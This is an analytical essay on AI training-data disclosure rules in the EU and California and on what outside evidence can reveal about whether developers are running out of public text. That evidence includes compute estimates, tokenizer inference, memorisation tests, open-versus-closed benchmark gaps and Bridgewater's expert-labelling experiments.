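Developers were slow to publish the summaries of training content that the EU requires. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five by 12 January 2026. In March, Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published none. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 is dated 29 July 2026, four days before the EU's AI Office could begin enforcing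 the rule.

By 7 August, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had found 39 summaries. Their running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had 80 summaries by early December, and 46 models for which they could find none, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. The list of models without summaries is preliminary, and one summary can sometimes cover several related models. Models released before August 2025 do not need a summary until August 2027.

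AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) grades developers' summaries of their training data for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to enforce their rights. GPT-6 Astra gets C+ and D+, Gemini 3 Pro C+ and C, and Claude Opus 5 C and D+. The two top marks go to small models from PleIAs. The lab complains that no developer had listed the specific websites it crawls and that most of those using Common Crawl did not give the version. Common Crawl publishes its archive in dated instalments, so outsiders who knew which ones a developer used could search them for particular pages.

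*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Zhang, Meinhardt et al., 2026) compares rules of this kind to nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. The EU summaries list types of training data without giving the amount of each.

In late August 2026 the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries and had stayed out of informal talks with the office. Such requests precede any formal proceedings, in which a company that has broken the rule risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide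 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement may produce the missing summaries, but a developer can comply fully without publishing the size of its training set.

### California's law and xAI's challenge

A similar California law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets covering twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). One topic is the number of data points, which developers can give as a general range. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported that the first documents from OpenAI and Anthropic gave broad descriptions without details of particular datasets.

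xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It argued that the law violates the US Constitution, partly by forcing companies to speak and partly by destroying their property in trade secrets. In early March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he did not rule that the law was constitutional. He found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*.

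Outsiders would not learn much more about private data if California won, because the existing documents are so general. A victory for xAI could matter more, because it would make it harder for any American state to demand exact figures later.

### Are there good reasons for secrecy?

According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI calls its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". The claim has some merit, because finding out which mixture of data produces a good model takes many expensive experiments. A competitor that learned a developer had devoted a tenth of its training to accounting tasks could copy that decision without repeating the experiments.

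Developers also have reason to fear more lawsuits like the one over Anthropic's pirated books, since a published list of sources would help other copyright owners find out whether their work was used. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab noticed that none of the summaries they had assessed by August mentioned a data source at issue in a current lawsuit about AI training. Publishing sources could also create a security risk, because someone who knew that a developer relied on a particular small website could plant misleading text there for the next model to learn.

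The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta*, a brief supporting California's right to require disclosure, argues that large technology companies control access to information about systems that affect everyone who goes online. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* says that xAI is claiming trade-secret protection for personal data and copyrighted works it obtained from other people.

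The reasons developers give for secrecy apply much more strongly to lists of sources than to token totals. Knowing that a company trained a model on 60 trillion tokens doesn't help an attacker or tell a novelist whether her book was included. The share of each kind of data is more sensitive, because it shows competitors where a developer puts its effort. But figures published a year late would reveal little, since developers replace their models every few months, and could still be used to test a forecast for 2028.

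### Working backwards from computing power

Since developers don't publish these totals, outsiders have to estimate them. They can often make a rough estimate of how much computation went into a model from the number of chips and the length of the training run. If *r* is the number of tokens per parameter, the formula from Epoch's forecast becomes:

*D* = √(*rC* / 6)

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The table gives the formula's results, in trillions of tokens, for that run and for one a tenth of its size. The results depend heavily on how much the model is overtrained.

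| Computation | Compute-optimal (20 tokens per parameter) | Fivefold overtraining (100) | Hundredfold overtraining (2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ operations | 13 | 29 | 130 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 41 | 91 | 410 |

The unknown ratio of tokens to parameters matters far more than errors in the estimate of computation. Developers don't publish the ratio, and it could plausibly lie anywhere between 20 and several hundred. If a model's true computation were twice the estimate, its training set would be only 41% larger at the same ratio. An outsider who knew the number of parameters wouldn't need the ratio, since *D* is *C* divided by 6*N*, but developers of closed models generally keep that number secret too.

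The last figure in the table is probably too high. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers training compute-optimal models to reach the limit of public text at about 400 trillion tokens and 5 × 10²⁸ operations. xAI would have reached that limit with a hundredth of the computation if it had overtrained by a factor of 100.

The estimate also depends on how much of the computation went into reinforcement learning. If half of Grok 4's computation did, the remaining half would imply 29 trillion pretraining tokens at the Chinchilla ratio instead of 41 trillion. The formula gives the total number of tokens processed, including repeats and synthetic text, so 41 trillion could mean 41 trillion different tokens from the web or 10 trillion used about four times.

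### What a tokenizer reveals

Before training a model, a developer builds a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes. It finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges that pair into a new symbol, and repeats this many thousands of times. The result is a list of merges whose order reflects how common each pair was.

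Hayase and colleagues, in *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), used this order to work out what the sample contained. Suppose "th" makes up 3% of letter pairs in English and 0.5% in German, while "ch" makes up 0.5% in English and 2.5% in German. If the tokenizer merged "th" first, "th" must have been the more common pair in the sample as a whole. With *p* as the English share, this means:

3*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) > 0.5*p* + 2.5(1 − *p*)

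The solution is *p* > 0.44, so more than 44% of the sample was English. One merge gives only a loose limit, but thousands together narrow the range a great deal. Hayase and colleagues recovered the proportions with high precision in tests on tokenizers whose training mixture they knew.

"Data Mixture Inference" estimates that 39% of the text used to build GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, and that about 60% of the text used to build the GPT-3.5 and Claude tokenizers was computer code. Such figures can show that a developer is collecting more of some language. But a company may build its tokenizer from a small sample with different proportions from the training set, and may reuse the tokenizer for later models, so the estimate for Claude does not establish that 60% of its training data was code.

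The method also can't separate private text from public text of the same kind. Hayase and colleagues need examples of a category to recognise it, and they distinguish categories by how often letters and words occur together. An airline's internal e-mails closely resemble other business English. Even if an outsider had a sample of them, ten billion tokens of these e-mails would make up 0.025% of a 40-trillion-token corpus, far too little to change the order of many merges.

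### What a memorised passage proves

A model sometimes repeats long passages of its training text word for word. A model that continues an obscure 300-word passage exactly has almost certainly trained on that passage or a copy. In 2023, a team that included researchers from Google DeepMind got ChatGPT to produce such passages by asking it to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped and produced other text, some of which the team found in a large collection of web pages.

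They could confirm a match only because they had their own copy of the page. If the model had produced an e-mail from a private archive, they would have had nothing to compare it with, so this kind of search is biased towards finding public text. An archive's owner could make the comparison. A former Spirit Airlines manager who had kept an unusual memo could also do so by giving Gemini the first half and checking whether it supplied the rest, although Google's removal of personal details might spoil the test.

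A positive result still reveals little about how much of a source was in the training data. If a model completes 50 of a newspaper's 1,000 articles, at least those 50 were probably in its training data in some form. The other 950 may have been there too, because models memorise only a small part of their training data. The test also can't show where the developer got an article, because the words are the same in a licensed archive, a crawled page and a reader's copy on a forum.

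Researchers also use a weaker test, which compares how well a model predicts a passage with how well it predicts similar text that it cannot have been trained on. If it predicts the passage much better, that suggests the passage was in the training data. But a model can also predict clichés and standard legal clauses well without having been trained on the particular document. For large models trained on most passages only once or a few times, the difference in prediction between training text and other text is often too small to be useful.

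### Token totals from open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish more, so their totals can roughly stand in for the missing ones. Epoch's historical trend starts from 10 trillion tokens in mid-2024 and implies about 58 trillion by mid-2026. The table compares six developers' published totals, in trillions of tokens, with the trend at the time of release.

| Model and developer | Released | Published total | Trend at that date |
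|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | April 2025 | About 40 | 20 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 36 | 20 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 15.5 | 25 |
| GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) | July 2025 | 23 | 25 |
| Trinity Large (Arcee AI) | January 2026 | 17 | 40 |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | February 2026 | 28.5 | 40 |

In 2025, the largest totals were well above the trend. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens and, within a year, Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion, a 2.7-fold increase, though the later figure includes images and video. The two totals from early 2026 are below the trend, and GLM-5's is half of what the trend implies for the middle of that year. Some of these totals include a lot of synthetic text, so the amount of human text is lower still.

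GLM-5 doesn't look like the product of a text shortage, although a shortage would explain the shortfall. Like many recent models, it uses only some of its parameters for each token, about 40 billion of 744 billion. Z.ai trained it on roughly 710 tokens per parameter in use, or 38 per parameter in total, both above the Chinchilla ratio of 20. A developer with plenty of chips and too little text would train a larger model on fewer tokens per parameter. Z.ai probably wanted a model that was cheap to run, and it had enough text to make one.

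The shortfall could also reflect a shift towards post-training, since a developer that spends its additional computing power on reinforcement learning does not need a larger pretraining set. Z.ai's total grew by about a quarter in seven months, or roughly 1.5 times a year instead of 2.4, which would fit either a shift or a shortage. To tell the two apart, outsiders would need to know how Z.ai divided its computing power. If pretraining computation stopped growing, the company had shifted its effort. If it kept growing quickly while the amount of text did not, a shortage would be more likely.

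The choice of models probably explains more of the gap than either. Epoch AI's trend describes the largest training sets in the world, and the companies that probably have them don't publish their totals. By the usual formula, GLM-5 took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain, roughly a seventieth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. A compute-optimal run with GLM-5's compute would need only about 5 trillion tokens, so the fact that Z.ai didn't use 58 trillion is almost no evidence of whether OpenAI or Google could.

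Which companies publish totals also changes over time. Meta published a training-data total for Llama 4 in 2025, but a year later it released Muse Spark as a closed model and disclosed only that it had used more than 10 trillion tokens of text. If companies stop publishing when their models become more competitive, the published totals will level off even if the real ones keep growing.

### Can public evidence settle the question?

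An agnostic would say that this evidence doesn't settle whether developers are running out of public text. Two developers could each train a model on 41 trillion tokens, with only the second short of public text. The first might use 40 trillion different web tokens and 1 trillion tokens of private text, and still have 60 trillion good web tokens left. The second might have only 8 trillion good web tokens, use them three times, and add 10 trillion synthetic tokens and 7 trillion from licensed archives and users.

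The two companies look the same from outside. Both tick the top band in the EU form, name Common Crawl and answer "yes" to questions about licensed, user and synthetic data. An estimate based on computing power gives about 41 trillion tokens for both, and their tokenizers could be identical. Both could also truthfully describe a mixture of public, private and synthetic data in their model cards. On this view, anyone outside the developer who claims to know whether private data has removed the limit is guessing.

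Outsiders don't need to know a developer's exact training mixture if they can show that no plausible mixture would change the conclusion. They can come close to showing this for existing text. A developer with Meta's 20 trillion usable tokens of posts, every printed book in the world and a year's worth of new text from ChatGPT's users would have about 38 trillion tokens on top of the roughly 100 trillion distinct usable tokens on the web. If training sets kept growing at the usual rate, the extra text would delay the date when Epoch forecasts they will match the supply of text by about four and a half months. No company is known to have all three sources, so the true delay is probably shorter.

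This reply is much weaker for in-house data, because nobody can put a limit on how many exercises a model might write or how many tasks experts might produce. The agnostic is right that disclosure alone would not be enough. Even if outsiders knew exactly what share of the data was synthetic, they would not know how much better the model would have been with the same amount of new human writing, and only a developer can run that experiment at full scale.

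Regulators could find out more than the public can. The AI Act allows the AI Office to demand technical documentation, which must include the number of data points and where they came from. But the office has to keep trade secrets confidential, so what it learns would not settle a public argument. Outsiders can still test the models without seeing the training data. A shortage that private and generated data could not make up for should eventually slow the models' improvement.

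## What model performance shows about scarcity

Outsiders can measure how good a closed developer's models are, even though they can't see the training data. The competing views on data lead to different expectations about how fast models improve, how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and which subjects models do best in.

| If this view is right | Overall progress | Lead of closed models | Differences between fields |
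|---|---|---|---|
| The limit on public text already binds | Slower, unless gains elsewhere make up for weaker pretraining | Small, since every developer has much the same web | Models do worst where the web has little text |
| Private and generated data remove the limit | No slowdown | Wide, if the best private data is exclusive | Models do best where a developer owns an archive or can check generated text |
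| The limit has moved to data that developers must pay for | Fast where they buy data, slow elsewhere | A delay of some months, until others buy similar data | Large, and in line with spending |

Computing power, staff and training methods affect all of these results too, so none of the comparisons is a clean test.

### Progress since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, into a single score. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. When Sutskever said in December 2024 that data had run out, models were improving almost twice as fast as they had before April. The pace has stayed close to that since. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scored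 159, a gain of about 13 points a year since GPT-5.

This is strong evidence against a general slowdown, though models might have improved even faster with more text. It is much weaker evidence about pretraining, because the index measures the finished model, not pretraining alone.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, and the best fit for those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Developers train reasoning models, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. These models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Pretraining could therefore have reached a limit in the same months without slowing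 measured progress.

OpenAI's models give a rough idea of how much each kind of training contributed. The scores come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Date | Score | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | Starting point |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 130 | Handles more than text |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 | Trained to reason |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137 | About ten times GPT-4's pretraining |
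| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Far more post-training, on a smaller model than GPT-4.5 |

Ten times as much pretraining and two years of better methods raised the score by 11 points between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Reasoning training raised it by about 12 points between GPT-4o and o1, if *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) is right to assume that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. So pretraining still worked, but OpenAI had found that reasoning training worked at least as well and used much less computing power.

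### Why GPT-5 was no test of the text supply

GPT-5 scored 13 points higher than GPT-4.5 with a smaller training run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's run took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, though it labels the estimate speculative. That is about a third of the compute needed for a run ten times the size of GPT-4's. At the Chinchilla ratio, GPT-5 would have needed only about 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta had used for Llama 3 more than a year earlier. If so, GPT-5's higher score doesn't show whether there is enough text to train a much larger model.

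Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains OpenAI's choice mainly by cost and time. New post-training techniques could improve a model far more cheaply than extra pretraining could. OpenAI was also in a hurry because Anthropic's models were beating its own at programming. Applying the same post-training to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments than OpenAI had time for, or post-training data it lacked.

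That last reason fits the view that developers are now limited by tasks they must pay for. But Epoch AI inferred that reason without inside information, and the deadline alone could explain what OpenAI did.

Post-training could improve models with little extra computation only for a short time. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase post-training computation tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it started at a hundredth of the pretraining computation, as was typical before September 2024, it would match pretraining after eight months. Each further increase would then take as much computation as a larger pretraining run. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to take more computation than GPT-4.5, unless a shortage of good pretraining text or RL environments prevented it. Runs of that size would be a real test of whether there is enough text.

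A developer could also test its own supply by training two identical models with the same computing power, one on all its usable text and one on two thirds of it. If the second model did just as well, the developer would have more text than it could use. If it did clearly worse, the developer would probably gain from more text.

### Gemini 3

Google's results suggest that pretraining still had room to improve. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 146 on the index in June 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 that November. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's technical leaders, wrote when Gemini 3 Pro was released that pretraining had brought a jump as large as any the team had seen. He also credited post-training, and the index doesn't measure their effects separately.

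Even if most of the eight points came from pretraining, Google may not have found new text. A larger model, better filtering or the many small improvements that Jeff Dean described could have had the same effect. Google could find out with four training runs of equal size, one for each combination of old or new methods with the old or new dataset. If the new methods brought most of the gain on the old dataset, that would show Google had learned to get more out of the same text. Most of the gain could instead come from using the new dataset with the old methods, which would show that Google had found better data, but it would still have to check how much of that data was private.

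For now, Gemini 3's performance is evidence against any claim that pretraining has stopped working. But it is also consistent with Borgeaud's statement that data has become limited, because better methods can make up for a shortage for a while.

### The gap between closed and open-weight models

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the closed models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were about four months ahead of the open-weight models that anyone can download. If exclusive data were decisive, the lead should be much larger. For each day since January, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The test is lenient, because an open-weight model only has to score higher in 5% of simulated recalculations of the index. If it must score higher on the actual index, the gap is six months. The average difference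 in score was 8 points, also about six months of progress at 15 points a year.

The difference in computing power alone might have produced a wider gap. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Computation for the largest training runs is growing fivefold a year, so a tenfold disadvantage corresponds to a lag of about 17 months. Yet Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, used about an eleventh of GPT-5's estimated training computation and scored 148, close to what GPT-5 had scored less than six months before.

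Whatever private data the closed developers have, it has not given them a large and lasting lead on these benchmarks. The data could still be important, because its benefits may be reaching their competitors.

Distillation can pass some of what a model learned from private data to another model. A closed developer may train a model on exercises that nobody else can buy, but any customer can train another model on that model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI notes that around 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

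The benefit of distillation varies with the subject and the size of the model, as the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 show. R1 correctly answered 71.5% of the questions in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the smallest model scored 83.9%, compared with R1's 97.3%.

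Epoch AI guesses from patchy evidence that distillation cuts the computing power a developer needs by a factor of several, but less than ten. If the factor were five, a tenfold disadvantage in computing power would shrink to a twofold one, or about five months of growth. That is close to the measured gap, although the factor of five is only an illustration.

In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Nathan Lambert (2026) thinks people overestimate the importance of distillation. He points to the market for RL environments, where the leading American developers pay enormous sums for new environments and the developers just behind them, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. He expects Chinese developers to keep up on a benchmark as long as someone can build an environment that resembles it. If he is right, purchased data could be essential to both groups, and the performance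 gap would partly reflect how long prices take to fall.

The comparison also isn't between private and public data, because developers of open-weight models publish the parameters but usually not the training data. Most of the leading developers are now Chinese companies, as Lambert (2026) observes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, and they buy data from American vendors as well as collecting their own. A fairer comparison would use a model such as Olmo 3, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data. Epoch AI says Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens. But its training data included text from other models, so it may have benefited indirectly from data that its developer never had.

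### What the benchmarks may miss

Private data may also teach skills that the usual benchmarks don't test. An airline's records could make a model better at rebooking stranded passengers without improving its mathematics score. Lambert says frontier developers are now moving into specialised work such as accounting, law and healthcare. The data in these fields is much more private than code, which is plentiful on the public site GitHub. He expects open-weight models to struggle there, but admits that evidence on these fields is very limited.

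He also trusts benchmarks less than he used to. Gemini 3 had excellent scores, yet he finds it largely irrelevant to the agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that companies are now testing. Epoch AI likewise warns that its index may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished. Developers of open-weight models may be tuning them more heavily to public benchmarks.

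The gap is wider on some more specialised tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, gives six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026 and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. Both are far shorter than the several years one might expect if the best data were out of reach.

Researchers disagree about whether the gap between open and closed models is growing. Epoch AI's previous average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, found that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era as in the one before. Both can be right, because SemiAnalysis measures how long open models take to match the first closed model of an era. Open models could do that sooner even if the best closed models stayed just as far ahead. 4o4 AI quotes Lambert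 as calling it "surprising" that the closed models' margin has not grown, given how much more computing power their developers have.

A closed developer could measure the value of its private data directly by training its next model twice with the same computing power, once with the private data and once with an equal amount of public text in its place. If the second model was one month behind the first, the private data would hardly matter. If it was a year behind, the small gap between closed and open-weight models would mean that competitors were getting similar data, or its benefits, in other ways. The developer would have to test both models on unfamiliar work as well as on the usual benchmarks, and repeat the experiment without text from competitors' models to see what distillation contributes.

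### Mathematics, programming and cybersecurity

Differences between fields are more informative, because a company's general advantages should help it in every field, while a dataset mostly helps in one. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three of four measures. Those three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately worked on. Progress continued on its earlier trend on the fourth, WeirdML, which tests whether models can solve unusual machine-learning problems by writing code.

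This is roughly what one would expect if progress followed the data that developers pay for. But programs can check answers in mathematics and programming, so reinforcement learning would work unusually well there even if the tasks were free. WeirdML also allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and there is only about a year of results from before reasoning models. A developer could test whether a lack of suitable tasks is holding its model back by buying a few thousand tasks in the style of WeirdML and seeing whether progress on new WeirdML problems speeds up.

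DePue attributes much of the past year's visible progress to carefully targeted data, including RL tasks and text for midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. He says it is no accident that OpenAI has pulled ahead in mathematics and Anthropic in cybersecurity. He argues that models resembled each other until now because they were all trained on much the same web data. DePue has worked at OpenAI and may well know what it collected, but he gives no figures for the data or the companies' leads.

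The public evidence on cybersecurity only partly supports him. The British government's AI Security Institute reported that in April 2026 two models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever seen. One was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but the other was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Perhaps both companies had bought similar data, but more likely some of the improvement came from the models getting better at programming and at working independently for longer, which helps with cyberattacks whether or not a model has trained on them.

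Open-weight models have also followed closed ones quickly. AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at narrow cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, and about as good at longer ones as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, still rated GLM-5.2 significantly below the strongest closed American models. If Anthropic's data gave it a lead over open-weight developers, that lead was less than a year.

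OpenAI's lead in mathematics is harder to trace to human-made data. A model can attempt the same problem thousands of times and learn from a checker, so a company that uses more computing power on mathematics may take the lead with the same problems as everyone else. DePue mentions dedicated research teams as well as data. A company that assigns its best researchers to a subject is likely to buy more data on it too, so outsiders can't easily separate the effects of the two.

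Each company could test his claim by training a model without its special tasks in one field and spending the same computing power on other tasks. If Anthropic left out its cyber tasks and the resulting model was much worse at cyber work but just as good at mathematics, targeted data would explain the lead. Exchanging datasets with a competitor would be an even better test because it would show whether the data works equally well for another developer, but neither company has much reason to agree.

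### Bridgewater's experts

Private judgements made a clear difference in an experiment published by Bridgewater, a large hedge fund. Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, from June 2026, describes how Bridgewater's researchers trained an open-weight model to sort documents as its investors would. The six tasks included deciding whether a news article was relevant to a senior investor, whether a central bank document signalled the direction of interest rates, and where the boilerplate began in an e-mail.

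Closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic got about half the answers right when the researchers only stated the task. Experts then wrote better instructions, which raised accuracy to around 75%. One change let the model label an article "relevant but uninteresting". This label suits news such as a small company's stock-market listing, which is financial but of little use to an investor who follows whole economies. The best closed model reached 78.2%. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies it as GPT-5.5.

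The researchers then trained Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on labelled examples. The first labels came from vendors' non-expert workers, and many were wrong. To save the experts' time, the researchers trained a model on these labels, tested it on the same examples and sent the experts only those where its answer differed from the label. The final model, trained on the corrected labels, scored 84.7% on separate test documents. It made about 30% fewer mistakes than the best closed model and cost about a fourteenth as much to run.

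Bridgewater attributes the result to the investors' labels rather than to public financial text. The result fits DePue's argument that useful knowledge is missing from the web because nobody has written it down. General progress in models also helped little, since GPT-5.4 was only marginally more accurate than GPT-5.2 on these tasks.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. The Qwen model trained on labelled examples of the tasks it was tested on, while the closed models had only instructions. Training on a narrow task usually helps, so GPT-5.5 might have won if it had trained on the same examples. The training method also mattered a great deal. With the expert-corrected labels and a standard form of reinforcement learning, the Qwen model reached only 73.5%, which is below the best closed model's score. Removing parts of the final method one at a time lowered accuracy to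 between 72% and 75% in three of the four cases.

Bridgewater also decided which answers counted as right. Investors at another firm might disagree about which articles are interesting, so part of the improvement may come from the model learning one company's preferences. The Decoder notes that the figures come from an internal evaluation. Both organisations stand to gain from the result, since Thinking Machines Lab sells Tinker, the service Bridgewater used to train the model.

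A better test would be to train the same Qwen model by the same method on the vendors' original labels and on the corrected ones, and to train a closed model on the corrected ones too. The difference between the two Qwen models would show how much the experts' corrections helped. If the closed model outperformed both, the original comparison would mainly have shown the benefit of training on the task. Having investors from a second firm label some of the test documents would show how much of the skill is useful outside Bridgewater.

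A follow-up by Bridgewater (2026) suggests that accurate data can matter more than secret data. It used BIRD, a public collection of questions paired with database queries that answer them. Checks found errors in 52.8% of one BIRD test set. Bridgewater trained the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on a corrected version of the training data, and the model scored 88.55% on a corrected test, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5. Bridgewater concludes that errors in the usual training data had been the limiting factor. Its model had again been trained for the task while the general-purpose models had not, and Bridgewater had helped check the test. Still, the original questions were public, and Bridgewater's contribution was finding the wrong answers.
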